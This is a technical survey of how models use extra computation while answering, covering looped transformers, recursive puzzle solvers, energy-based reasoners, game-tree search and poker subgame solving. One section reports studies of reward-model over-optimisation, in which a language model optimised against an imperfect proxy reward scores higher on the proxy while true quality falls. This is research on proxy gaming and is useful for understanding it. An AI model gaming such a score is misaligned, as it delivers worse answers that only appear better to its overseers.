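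Ouro's training rewarded good answers at loops one to four but did not score loop five, so the state could reach a good answer and then move away from it, as happens with the adding rule.

The random loop counts may explain why Geiping and colleagues' model continued to improve, but the two models also differed in size, data and architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loop counts. Anil and colleagues argued that path independence requires input injection, and Ouro's block receives the encoded text only at the first loop.

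### Stopping early and saving memory

The exit gate also lets Ouro use fewer loops on easy tokens. After each loop, the model calculates the probability that it would have stopped by then, and exits once this reaches a chosen threshold. For example, suppose the gate gives a 20% chance of stopping after the first loop and, if the model continues, a 50% chance after the second. The chance of having stopped by the second loop is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%, so with a threshold of 50%, the model exits after the second loop.

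Zhu and colleagues improved the gate by freezing the rest of the model and training the gate to continue only when another loop would noticeably reduce the prediction error. With this gate, the smaller model scored about 66% on MMLU with an average of 2.5 loops, close to its score with all four. A simpler rule, stopping the loops when the state changed by less than a set amount, came within one or two points of the trained gate. So the size of the change is a fairly good guide to when this model can stop, as it was for some of the Sudoku networks.

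While the model writes its answer, it can save memory by keeping only the stored results from the last loop. This cut memory use to a quarter and left accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, almost unchanged at 78.9%. Keeping only the results from the first loop lowered accuracy to 18.7%, so the later loops evidently produce information that the first doesn't.

### What looping adds

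Zhu and colleagues tested whether looped models do better because they remember more facts or because they combine facts better. To test memory, they trained small models to memorise invented biographies and estimated how much information each model had stored. Looped and ordinary models both stored about two bits per weight, so looping did not increase their memory for facts.

Repeating layers did help models combine facts. In one task, models had to compute nested sums and products modulo 23 (keeping only the remainder after division by 23) without writing any intermediate results. On the longest expressions, with up to 24 operations, an ordinary three-layer model was right 11.0% of the time. A three-layer block that ran four times reached 92.2%, while an ordinary model with 12 separate layers, which does the same amount of computation, reached only 34.8%. Reusing the layers seems to have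 helped the model learn a single procedure for all levels of the expression instead of relearning it at each depth.

The 1.4-billion-weight Ouro scored 71.0% on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, about the same as the 4-billion-weight model Qwen3. But four passes through Ouro's layers take roughly as much computation as one pass through a model four times its size, so looping reduced the number of weights needed but not the computation. On MMLU, which depends more on stored facts, Qwen3 scored higher, with 73.2% to Ouro's 67.4%.

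*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for looped transformers' advantage in combining facts. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model must first identify John Lennon and then recall his wife. An ordinary transformer tends to retrieve the first fact in its early layers and the second in later ones. If training has stored the fact about Lennon's wife only in the early layers, the later layers can't retrieve it. A looped transformer runs the early layers again, so it can retrieve the fact there.

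They tested this on an invented world of 2,000 people and things with 40,000 facts. Some facts appeared in training only on their own, never as part of a two-step question. Neither an ordinary four-layer transformer nor an eight-layer one could answer two-step questions about those facts, however long it trained. A four-layer block with two loops learned to answer them after about 7,000 passes through the data, and one with four loops took about 2,000.

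### Fixed, random and learned loop counts

The same researchers then tested whether extra loops after training would let a model answer questions with longer chains of facts than it had practised on. They trained some models with a fixed number of loops and others with a number drawn at random for each batch of examples, between two and eight. More loops at test time let the models follow longer chains, and random loop counts during training gave the best results. This supports the idea that random counts contributed to the gains in Geiping and colleagues' model.

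Even so, Kohli and colleagues found that overthinking kept the models from answering questions with very long chains. They had deliberately used a simple looped transformer without input injection. Preventing the decline on chess puzzles required both input injection and progressive training, so random loop counts alone may not be enough here either.

In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026) trained a three-layer block to add binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits and tested it on numbers of 20 to 60 digits. Some training runs produced models that handled much longer numbers, while others, with the same design and similar accuracy on short numbers, failed on numbers slightly longer than 20 digits. Average scores can hide this difference between runs.

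Looping made it possible for a transformer to learn a good procedure, but training did not reliably produce one. The standard deviation between runs was 8.7 percentage points when every example used 20 loops and 12.2 points when the number of loops equalled the number of digits. Ordinary transformers with 3 or 60 layers varied by less than one point, but only because they all did badly. Raising the fixed number of loops from 10 to 20 extended the average model's range and also increased the spread.

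Kuo and colleagues attribute the variation to the link between length and loop count. If seven-digit sums always run for seven loops, a model can come to depend on stopping after exactly seven. To remove this link, they added a random number between −5 and 5 to the loop count during training. Runs then differed less, and each model's answers stayed correct over a wider range of loops. Adding a number between −10 and 10 also made runs differ less, but typical accuracy was lower than with the narrower range.

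They then let the model learn its own distribution of loop counts with a method called RL-Halting. A small component assigns a probability to each stopping point. During training, the method samples one stopping point, measures the error of the answer there, and makes that point more likely if the error was low. RL-Halting had the highest accuracy and the smallest spread between runs on addition and two of the three other tasks.

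These accuracies are generous because, for each problem, Kuo and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it was right after any of the loops they tested. This measure is useful for finding out whether a model ever reaches the solution, but a user who doesn't know the correct answer couldn't choose the loop this way. Kuo and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy with each method's own stopping rule, and found that more stable models lost less accuracy. Stability was not always enough, because RL-Halting sometimes led runs to the same procedure even though it did not extend to longer problems.

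### Looping before a model commits to a word

Diffusion language models use loops differently. They start with blanks and fill in several at a time over a series of steps, rather than writing from left to right. A word normally stays in place once the model has filled it in, so a poor choice made too early can cause errors in every later step.

*dLoop* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts an existing diffusion language model, LLaDA, to compute for longer before each choice. The first 16 of its 32 layers still encode the text, the next six form a loop, and the last ten predict the missing words. The text stays fixed during the extra loops, much as the Sokoban board does during a thinking step.

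To form the input to each extra loop, the model multiplies each number in the previous state by a learned factor between 0 and 1, then adds a fresh copy of the encoded text. A factor of 0.9 shrinks a number by a tenth. This scaling stops the part carried over directly from growing with every loop, but the six layers that follow can still enlarge it, so the whole update isn't necessarily a contraction.

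Li and colleagues trained the model with different numbers of extra loops for different examples. It solved 76.3% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 72.6% for the original LLaDA, and did slightly better on two sets of programming problems. Both models scored 32.2% on a harder mathematics test. When Li and colleagues counted each extra loop as 6/32 of a full pass, the new model still filled in several words per step, while LLaDA filled in one. Some of the improvement may come from the additional training and a new rule for choosing which blanks to fill, neither of which the original model had. Accuracy declined beyond two extra loops, so combining varied training depths with input injection did not produce a model that could loop indefinitely without losing accuracy.

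### Small recursive models for puzzles

In 2025, two much smaller models solved puzzles that were hard for large language models. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced a network of 27 million weights that learned from about 1,000 examples. It has two interacting parts that update at different rates, a design its creators based on the brain. The network scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid.

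Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, replaced the two parts with a single two-layer network of 7 million weights, the Tiny Recursive Model, and raised the score to 45%. On the harder ARC-AGI-2 it scored 8%. The model keeps a draft answer y and a working state z. With x as the puzzle and f as the network, *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) gives updates that amount to

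z ← f(z, y + x), several times

y ← f(y, z), once

The inner loop works on the problem using the current draft, and the second line then revises the draft. An outer loop repeats this cycle up to 16 times.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, tested the Hierarchical Reasoning Model on unpublished puzzles. The model scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2, a score that the organisation did not consider meaningful progress. To find the source of the gains, ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* examined the model's main components separately. An ordinary transformer of similar size did almost as well as the two-speed hierarchy. The outer loop, which repeatedly refines the model's output, made a large difference, especially when used during training. The training data also mattered, and the model seemed to learn the particular puzzles in the evaluation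 more than skills that carried over between puzzles.

The outer loop helped most during training, so its benefit doesn't come only from extra computing time when answering. Training the model to correct its own drafts may have taught it a better update, which then produces a good answer quickly. Consistent with this, *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that the Tiny Recursive Model achieved most of its final accuracy at the first step of the outer loop and stopped improving after a few more.

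Spending computing time on repeated attempts did help. The standard test runs the model on about 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle, with the grid turned or the colours swapped, and takes a vote among the answers. This raised accuracy by nearly 11 percentage points over a single attempt. When the study replaced the label that identifies each puzzle with a blank or random one, accuracy fell to zero. The model therefore relies on what it learned about individual puzzles in training, and more loops can't supply that for a puzzle it doesn't recognise.

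On Sudoku, by contrast, Krishna and colleagues found that Tiny Recursive Models solved many more puzzles when they ran for 512 steps instead of 16. The rules of Sudoku are the same in every puzzle, so a model that has learned them can keep applying them to a difficult grid. In ARC-AGI, each puzzle has its own rule, and repeating an update helps little if the model hasn't found that rule in the first few steps.

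## Networks that improve an answer by descending a learned objective

In a looped transformer or a Tiny Recursive Model, the next state comes straight out of the network's layers, and no score of the current draft guides the change. Another design trains a network to score drafts. The network takes a problem x and a candidate answer y and outputs a single number E(x, y), called the energy, which should be low when y fits x and high when it doesn't. To solve a problem, the program uses this energy as the objective for run-time optimisation, starting from a random y:

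y(k+1) = y(k) − a ∇E(x, y(k))

Here ∇E is the gradient of the energy and a is the step size. The steps change the answer but not the network's weights.

### Why harder problems need more steps

Suppose an answer consists of two numbers, with errors u and v, and the energy is

E = ½(u² + 100v²)

This surface is a long, narrow valley, with a curvature of 1 in the u direction and 100 in the v direction. With a step size of 1/100, each step subtracts 1% of u and all of v. The error v is therefore zero after one step, but u takes about 460 steps to reach 1% of its original size. Longer steps would shrink u faster but overshoot in the v direction. At a step size of 1/40, for example, each step multiplies v by −1.5, so the size of v keeps growing.

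If the curvatures are 1 and 1,000, the step size has to be smaller. At 1/1,000, u shrinks as 0.999ᵏ and takes about 4,600 steps to reach 1% of its starting value, ten times as many as the easier problem needs under the same rule.

We can also use the energy to track progress without knowing the correct answer. If both errors start at 1, the energy falls from 50.5 to 0.49 after one step and to 0.07 after 100. It doesn't fall in proportion to each error, though. The first step removes 99% of the energy but only 1% of the error u.

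### Learning the energy

In *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Minimization*, Du, Li and colleagues (2022) trained networks to compute the energy. For each training problem, they started from a random answer, took five descent steps on the energy, and adjusted the network's weights to bring the result closer to the correct answer.

Training with so few steps can leave the correct answer away from the energy's lowest point. Suppose the correct answer is 4.1 and the energy is (y − 10)²/2. Starting from 0 with a step size of 0.1, five steps bring y to about 4.1, so the error is almost zero and training barely changes the energy function. With more steps, y continues towards 10, and the energy keeps falling while the answer gets worse. To prevent this, Du and colleagues saved some of the answers that descent had produced and used them as starting points later in training. This cut the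 error on a shortest-path task from 0.049 to 0.029. Progressive training, which kept the maze networks from overthinking, uses much the same idea.

The baselines were a one-pass network, an LSTM and two other iterative networks, and all the iterative methods were trained with five steps. The tasks included adding lists of 400 numbers, filling in the missing half of a matrix, inverting a matrix, and finding shortest-path lengths in a graph. On problems harder than those in training, energy descent had about 1/75 of the best baseline's error at addition and less than half its error on shortest paths. On the two matrix tasks it was only 1% to 2% better. Its error kept falling beyond five steps, especially on harder problems, while several of the other iterative methods got worse.

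The LSTM was a weak baseline because it had barely learned the task. Even on additions as hard as those in training, its error was eight times that of the one-pass network. As with the LSTM that played Sokoban, its failure to improve with more steps is little evidence about recurrence in general.

Du and colleagues chose the step size for each test by checking that the energy fell smoothly. They found that harder problems needed smaller steps, as we would expect from the quadratic example if harder problems have steeper valleys.

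They also argued on theoretical grounds for learning an energy, because checking an answer can be much easier than producing one. Their example is 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that every condition in a list holds. An energy that counts the broken conditions is quick to compute, whereas a one-pass network that solved every such problem would, under a standard assumption, have to grow exponentially with the number of variables. However, finding the energy's lowest point may still take an exponential number of steps.

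### From smooth energies to sharp ones

The 2022 method struggled with discrete answers, such as the digits in a Sudoku. Du, Mao and Tenenbaum (2024), in *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Diffusion*, point out that the energy for 3-SAT has steep minima surrounded by flat regions. In a flat region the gradient is close to zero, so descent has almost no direction to follow.

Their solution was to learn ten energies for the same problem, ranging from smooth to sharp. Descent starts on the smoothest, which can guide an answer that is far from correct, and each result becomes the starting point for descent on the next energy. To train the energies, the researchers added noise to a correct answer and trained the gradient to match the noise, so that a descent step would remove it. This is faster than running the whole descent during training. They also trained each energy to be lower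 for the correct answer than for corrupted copies. At run time, the program keeps a step only if it lowers the energy.

The resulting network solved 62.1% of Sudoku puzzles that had fewer given digits than most of its training puzzles. The best baseline, a recurrent network called RRN, solved 28.6% of them, although RRN did slightly better on puzzles as hard as those in training. Much of the gain came from repeated steps. A version trained without the corrupted copies solved 45.1% of the harder puzzles with one step on each energy and 59.7% with several.

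On harder matrix inversion problems, increasing the number of steps from 10 to 40 lowered the error by about 2%, from 0.2110 to 0.2063. This improvement is far smaller than the one on Sudoku, though Du and colleagues call it substantial.

### Energy-Based Transformers

Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025) applied the method to language in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*. Their model starts with random probabilities for the next token, scores how well they fit the preceding text, and adjusts them by gradient descent. The researchers measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

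On text unlike the training data, extra computation lowered perplexity by up to 29%. An ordinary transformer gained nothing because it makes only one pass per token. A looped transformer would have been a more informative baseline.

*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes two uses of extra computation in such models. More steps refine each candidate, while more restarts produce additional candidates to compare by their energies. Gladstone and colleagues measured both on a bracket-matching test, first with the full training method and then with parts of it left out. The table shows the percentage improvement in perplexity.

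| Training method | Longer descent | Longer descent and choice of lowest energy |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 7.19 | 18.7 |
| Fixed step size | −1.47 | 0.19 |
| Fixed number of steps | 0.00 | 9.65 |
| No added noise | 17.2 | 17.0 |
| No saved answers as starting points | 14.8 | 17.8 |

With the full method, most of the gain came from comparing candidates. Without the noise that normally makes descent explore, a single longer descent did almost as well, and comparing candidates added nothing. Varying the step size during training was essential. It prevents the model from depending on one schedule, as random loop counts do in looped transformers.

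Each step takes a lot of computation because it needs a gradient as well as a score, and training needs gradients of gradients. In a comparison on removing noise from images, the energy model used 1% of the forward passes of a diffusion transformer, which removes noise step by step, and matched or beat it. That count leaves out the gradient computations, so the reduction in computation was smaller than 99%, though probably still large.

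Gladstone and colleagues expect energy models to overtake ordinary transformers at the scale of modern language models, because the energy models improved faster as training grew. This is a long extrapolation, since the largest model they trained had 800 million weights. In one comparison, the energy model predicted text from its training distribution slightly worse than an ordinary transformer (a perplexity of 33.4 against 31.4) but did better on three of four other tests.

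### Replacing the energy with a learned update

*Energy-Based Reasoners* (Chen, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) compared energy descent with a directly learned recurrent update. Three of its five authors had also worked on Energy-Based Transformers, so this isn't an independent test. The network has only 1.8 million weights. Its energy function scores an internal state, and a readout produces the answer from that state. Each iteration has 21 descent steps.

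The table shows the percentage of hard Sudoku puzzles solved after different numbers of iterations. The figures for the other two models come from earlier work, and a dash means that no result was reported for that number of iterations.

| Model | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-Based Reasoner | 92.0 | 96.8 | 98.7 | 99.4 | – | – |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 79.3 | 83.6 | 86.6 | – | 90.4 | 92.1 |
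| Looped transformer | 50.0 | 61.7 | 64.5 | – | 65.8 | 66.1 |

The energy model was trained with at most four iterations, but each doubling of the iteration count from 8 to 64 removed more than half of its remaining failures. Each of its iterations took about half as much computation as one iteration of the Tiny Recursive Model.

When Chen and colleagues replaced the descent step with a learned update and kept the rest of the training method, accuracy fell from 98.96% to 60.05%. This suggests that their design depends heavily on the energy. However, recurrent networks with their own training methods do far better than this altered version, and the best one in the paper's comparison, Looped Flows, solved 97.9% of the puzzles with a single attempt.

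The energy model's performance also depended on a training penalty that encouraged the state to settle when its answer was correct and to keep moving when it was wrong. Without this penalty, it solved only 45.32%, less than the learned update solved with the penalty. Each of these variants was trained only once, so the exact sizes of the differences are uncertain.

With the penalty, the program could end each run when the gradient became small. Runs then took 5.6 iterations on average instead of 64, with no change in accuracy. On 30 × 30 mazes, the advantage over Looped Flows was much smaller, with 87.4% solved compared with 86.7%. The benchmark accepts only one shortest path even when there are several, so it marked many valid answers wrong. Counting any shortest path as correct raised the score to 94.1%.

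### One pass against many steps

Sparse coding allows a cleaner comparison between amortised computation and run-time optimisation, because both methods can use the same objective. The task is to explain a list of numbers x as a mixture of a few entries from a dictionary, where each entry is itself a list of numbers. If D holds the entries and s holds the amount of each, the best s minimises

‖x − Ds‖² + λ‖s‖₁

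The first term measures what the mixture leaves unexplained. The second term, weighted by λ, adds up the sizes of the amounts, which pushes most of them to zero. Researchers use such mixtures to break the internal activity of a language model into parts that people can interpret.

A program can find s by descent for each new x. A sparse autoencoder instead uses a trained encoder, usually one layer of weights followed by a simple nonlinear function, to compute s in a single pass. The amortisation gap is the difference in quality between the encoder's s and the best s.

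The gap can arise when two entries are similar. Suppose x equals entry A, and entry B has a similarity of 0.8 to A. An encoder that measures how similar x is to each entry gives A an amount of 1 and B an amount of 0.8. Descent compares B only with the part of x that A leaves unexplained. As A's amount approaches 1, almost nothing is left for B to explain, and the penalty pushes B's amount to zero.

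A trained encoder could learn to handle this case. But O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2025) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that no encoder with this simple design can recover every sparse mixture, even when recovery is possible. The proof assumes that the dictionary has more entries than x has numbers and that a mixture can contain at least two entries.

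They then tested the methods on artificial data with 16 dictionary entries, three of which were active at a time. When every method used the true dictionary, starting with the encoder's answer and optimising it further gave the most accurate amounts. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding, which optimises during training too, scored over 10% higher than the others on correlation with the true amounts. Optimising at run time with the autoencoder's dictionary gave about the same result as its encoder, probably because an imperfect dictionary makes the objective wrong.

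On real activity from the language model GPT-2, sparse coding lost its advantage. After 100 optimisation steps, its reconstruction error was 0.070, compared with 0.061 for the simple one-pass encoder and 0.055 for an encoder with an extra layer. The comparison isn't quite fair, since sparse coding used about half as many dictionary entries per explanation as the simple encoder, and O'Neill and colleagues had not tuned it for this scale. Still, improving the encoder gave a better result here with less computation. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the gap between the two methods closes if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough, so the gap is a limit of particular encoders, not of one-pass computation in general.

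### Descending to a wrong answer

Descent can stop at a local minimum, a point lower than its surroundings but not the lowest overall. The energy (y² − 1)² + 0.3y has its lowest point near −1.04 and a shallower minimum near 0.96. With small steps, descent from any start above about 0.08 leads to the shallower minimum, and further steps only bring y closer to it. Noise can carry an answer over the hump between the two minima, and a new random start may fall on the side that leads to the lower one. The sequence of smooth and sharp energies is also meant to keep descent from stopping at a poor local minimum.

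Better optimisation doesn't help if the lowest-energy answer is wrong. Du and colleagues found that their 2024 network sometimes gave a Sudoku board with mistakes a lower energy than the correct board. In that case a perfect optimiser would return the wrong board, and a poor one might do better by stopping early.

Chen and colleagues found a systematic version of this problem in mazes. Their energy is a sum over the squares of the maze, and the learned values were at first negative for squares on the route. If each such square contributes −1, a direct route of 20 squares has an energy of −20 and a detour of 26 squares has −26, so descent leads to the detour. The researchers fixed this by preventing any square from contributing a negative value, after which longer routes tended to have higher energy. The flaw would have done less harm in Sudoku, because every solution fills the same number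 of squares.

### Optimising too hard against an imperfect score

A reward model is a network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured how answers deteriorate as optimisation against an imperfect reward model increases. It used one reward model, called the gold standard, in place of human judges, and trained other reward models on its judgements. It then optimised a language model's answers against these imperfect copies and scored the results with the gold standard.

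The experiments optimised with either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers. Only best-of-n adds computation at the time of answering, but both can lead to over-optimisation, in which the copy's score keeps rising while the gold score falls.

For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from their starting point. The numbers α and β depend on the reward model, and zero is the original model's score. With α = 2 and β = 1, the gold score is 2.0 at d = 1, peaks at 2.7 when d = 2.7, and falls back to zero at d = 7.4. At d = 10 it is −3.0, so the answers are much worse than before optimisation. In this formula, the score always returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks,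 whatever the values of α and β.

The copy's score keeps rising past the peak, so finding the peak requires other evidence of quality, such as human judgements of a sample of answers.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true quality. A simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the evidence supports the rise and fall more strongly than this exact curve. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse. More preference data might delay the peak, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 work found no explicit law for the effect of the amount of data.

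An energy network that trains through its own descent has some protection against errors in its learned objective, because whenever descent finds a wrong answer to a training problem, training changes the energy to correct it. A reward model, by contrast, may never have seen the unusual answers that an optimiser finds. This protection may be why Chen and colleagues' Sudoku network could run for 16 times its training length without losing accuracy. It is weaker on unfamiliar problems, where training has not corrected the energy at the points that descent reaches.

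## Game programs that search a tree of moves

Game programs also use a learned score to choose their answers, but they explore many possible continuations of the game instead of adjusting one candidate in small steps. They record how each continuation turned out. The continuations form a tree with the current position as its root. Each legal move leads to a new position, which has legal moves of its own. In chess or Go the tree is far too large to explore completely, so a program has to decide which parts to examine.

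AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind, and AlphaZero, its successor for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), use Monte Carlo tree search guided by a neural network. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each legal move, called the prior, and an estimate of the result, called the value. A value of 1 means a certain win for the player to move, and −1 means a certain loss.

### One simulation

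The search consists of many simulations, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe step by step. Each simulation starts at the root and selects a line of play. At every position along the line, the program takes the move a with the highest

Q(a) + c P(a) √N / (1 + n(a))

Here n(a) is the number of earlier simulations that took move a from this position, and N is the total for all moves from it. P(a) is the prior. Q(a) is the average value, for the player choosing the move, of the positions that earlier simulations reached through a. The constant c sets the weight of the second term. Q(a) favours moves that have turned out well, while the second term favours moves that have a high prior from the network but that few simulations have taken so far.

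The line ends at a position the search has not yet evaluated. The program expands it by adding its legal moves to the tree, each with a count of zero, and runs the network once to get their priors and the position's value. It passes this value back up the line, reversing the sign at each change of player, and updates the count and average of every move along the way. If a move had an average of 0.5 after four visits and the fifth returns −0.5, its average falls to 0.3.

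When the time or the allotted number of simulations runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits from the root. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, the network's priors limit the breadth of the search, because the program rarely visits moves with low priors, and its values limit the depth, because the program can judge a position without playing the game to the end.

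### Overruling a wrong first guess

Suppose a position has two moves and c is 1. The network gives move A a prior of 0.9 and move B a prior of 0.1, but A leads to positions worth 0.2 and B to positions worth 0.6. For simplicity, the program has both values from the start, and they never change. Each visit to a move raises its count and so lowers its score, and the program always visits the move with the higher score. This keeps the two scores close, so we can find each move's share of the visits by setting the scores equal.

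After 100 visits, for example, A has had about 21 and scores 0.2 + 0.9 × 10/22, or 0.61. B has had about 79 and scores 0.6 + 0.1 × 10/80, also 0.61. This calculation gives the first column of shares in the table. The second column uses AlphaGo Zero's actual rule, which gives every untried move a Q of zero, and assumes that A receives the first visit.

| Total visits | B's share if both values are known | B's share if untried moves start at zero |
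|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47% | 0% |
| 25 | 62% | 32% |
| 100 | 79% | 79% |

With both values known, B overtakes A after about 12 visits, and the program would play B from then on. Under AlphaGo Zero's rule, the program doesn't visit B until the eighteenth simulation, but then visits only B until it has caught up. By 100 visits, the starting assumption no longer matters.

The search corrects the network's first guess by comparing the two moves' values and counting the visits to each. The prior's influence fades as the counts grow, because the second term is divided by the move's own visits but grows only with the square root of the total, while the difference in Q doesn't fade. After 10,000 visits, B's share would be about 98%. If the value network had wrongly scored B's positions at 0.1, further visits would only have confirmed the preference for A.

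### The same network with and without search

Silver and colleagues measured how much search adds to AlphaGo Zero by entering its network in a tournament without search, where it played the move with the highest prior probability. They rated players on the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead corresponds to about a 75% chance of winning. The network scored 3,055 alone and 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. If the scale holds over so large a gap, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

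The weights were the same in both cases, so the gain came from computation during play. But the network alone was nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, the program that beat the European champion in 2015 and scored 3,144 with search running on 176 graphics processors. The network's skill also came partly from search, because in training AlphaGo Zero played against itself using 1,600 simulations per move. Training then moved the priors towards the search's visit counts and the values towards the results of the games. The network thus learned to predict immediately what a search took 0.4 seconds to find, and a better network made the next search stronger. This is amortised computation in which the program's own search supplies the answers the network learns from.

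AlphaZero's strength also rose with thinking time. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) compared it with Stockfish, the leading chess program of the time, and the shogi program Elmo. AlphaZero gained more from extra time than either, and it lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish at one minute per move. It examined 80,000 chess positions per second and Stockfish examined 70 million, so AlphaZero's network must have directed the search to much more useful positions.

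### Exchanging training for search

A developer with limited computation can use it to train a better network or to search longer with an existing one. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much of one can replace a given amount of the other in Hex, where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with a chain of tokens. He used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks of different sizes on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9.

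Jones trained the networks with search trees of 64 positions, then tested some of those for the 9 × 9 board with trees of 1 to 512 positions. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which re-analyses one of his curves, notes that the differences in strength must come entirely from search during play, because the amount of search in training never varied. Each network's strength followed an S-shaped curve, rising steeply at medium tree sizes and flattening at large ones. Some of this flattening is unavoidable, because nothing can improve on perfect play, which Jones's best programs had practically reached.

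Training a program with ten times as much computation cut the computation it needed during play by a factor of about 15, for the same playing strength. For example, a program that needed 300 units of computation per move would need only about 20 after ten times the training. The reduction stops when the search examines only a single position.

Whether more training or more search takes less computing overall depends on how much the program will be used, because training happens once and search happens at every move. Suppose the original training took as much computing as searching for a million moves. Ten times the training adds as much computing as searching for another nine million moves, and each later move then needs a fifteenth as much computing as before. The extra training reduces total computing after about 9.6 million moves.

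Jones had expected that the same improvement would take much less computation during play than during training, and was surprised that training could replace computation during play so easily. His explanation for the expected difference was that search has to find a good move only for the current position, whereas training has to improve play across all positions.

Jones also found that a program with twice as much training computation as its opponent won about two-thirds of their games. A simple model gives the same result. Each player draws one random number per unit of computation, and the player with the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent therefore wins two-thirds of the time. Training in Hex might resemble collecting strategies at random and using the best one, like the guesser with a perfect checker, though Jones acknowledges that the match could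 be a coincidence.

*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports a similar relation between strength and training computation in Connect Four and Pentago. The regular rise in strength therefore seems general, at least for games on small boards. The evidence for the exchange rate of 10 to 15 is much narrower, because it comes from one game with small networks.

### A language model guided by search

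In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) used a language model in place of AlphaZero's network. Their transformer has 2.7 billion weights, and they trained it only on text records of board games. Given a position, it writes out the legal moves with an estimated chance of winning for each. It can also write the position that follows a move, so in chess the search doesn't need a separate program that knows the rules.

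The table shows Elo ratings from the 2025 version of the paper. Ratings in different columns are not comparable.

| Simulations per move | Chess | Connect Four | Hex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,923 | 98 | 713 |
| 100 | 2,988 | 342 | 884 |
| 250 | 3,088 | 428 | 1,002 |
| 500 | 3,131 | 445 | 1,048 |
| 1,000 | 3,157 | 499 | – |
| 2,000 | 3,209 | – | – |

Strength rose with every increase in search. Between 100 and 2,000 simulations, the program's chess rating rose by about 50 points each time the number of simulations doubled, enough to raise its expected score against an equal opponent from 50% to 57%.

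Some of the first gain in Connect Four and Hex may come from a change in how moves were ranked. Without search, the model ranked moves in those games by its single most likely estimate, while the searching versions used the average over all its estimates. In chess, switching to the average added 48 points. Schultz and colleagues also warn that the chess ratings are approximate, because they tied the ratings to a scale for fast games and the searching versions were too slow to play at that speed.

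In a second experiment, the model was trained to write a small search tree as text before choosing a move. Its chess rating rose as the trees became larger. In one position, it initially chose to move its queen to d6. After writing out its top three moves and the replies to them, it switched to capturing on g6, the only winning move.

### Searching with hidden cards

In chess, the best move depends only on the current position and what can follow it. In poker, players can't see each other's cards, so how often an opponent who bets has a strong hand depends on what that opponent would have done with other hands. A program that searches only from the current situation can miss this and play worse.

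Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, use a small game to show the problem. A coin lands heads or tails, and only the first player sees it. She can sell the coin, which on average earns her $0.50 if it landed heads and costs her $0.50 if it landed tails. Or she can play, and the second player guesses how the coin landed. She loses $1 if he is right and wins $1 if he is wrong.

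He does best to guess heads 25% of the time, which holds her average winnings to zero. If tails were the valuable side to sell, he should guess heads 75% of the time. The guessing stage is the same in both versions, but his best strategy depends on the value of selling, even though she can no longer sell by the time he guesses.

Suppose the second player starts with a rough strategy of guessing heads half the time, guessing tails a quarter of the time and otherwise forfeiting, which gives the first player $1. Against this, she can average $0.50 by selling heads and playing tails. He then searches for a better strategy, assuming that she plays three-quarters of her heads and half of her tails, so that a coin she plays is heads 60% of the time. Under that assumption, his best reply is to guess heads every time. But this makes his strategy worse, because she can now sell every head for $0.50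 and win $1 with every tail, for an average of $0.75.

Brown and Sandholm describe safe methods that avoid this. While working out the new strategy, the program gives its imagined opponent the option to leave and collect what she could have won against the old strategy. The new strategy must ensure that she gains nothing by staying, whichever side the coin shows. This ensures that the program is no more exploitable than before. A strategy's exploitability is how much more it loses to a perfect opponent than optimal play would.

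In 2017, Libratus became the first program to defeat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. The game has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, so Libratus prepared a strategy in advance by solving a simplified version. During a hand, it then solved in more detail the part of the game it had reached, and repeated this as the hand went on. Brown and Sandholm report that repeating this step leads to much lower exploitability.

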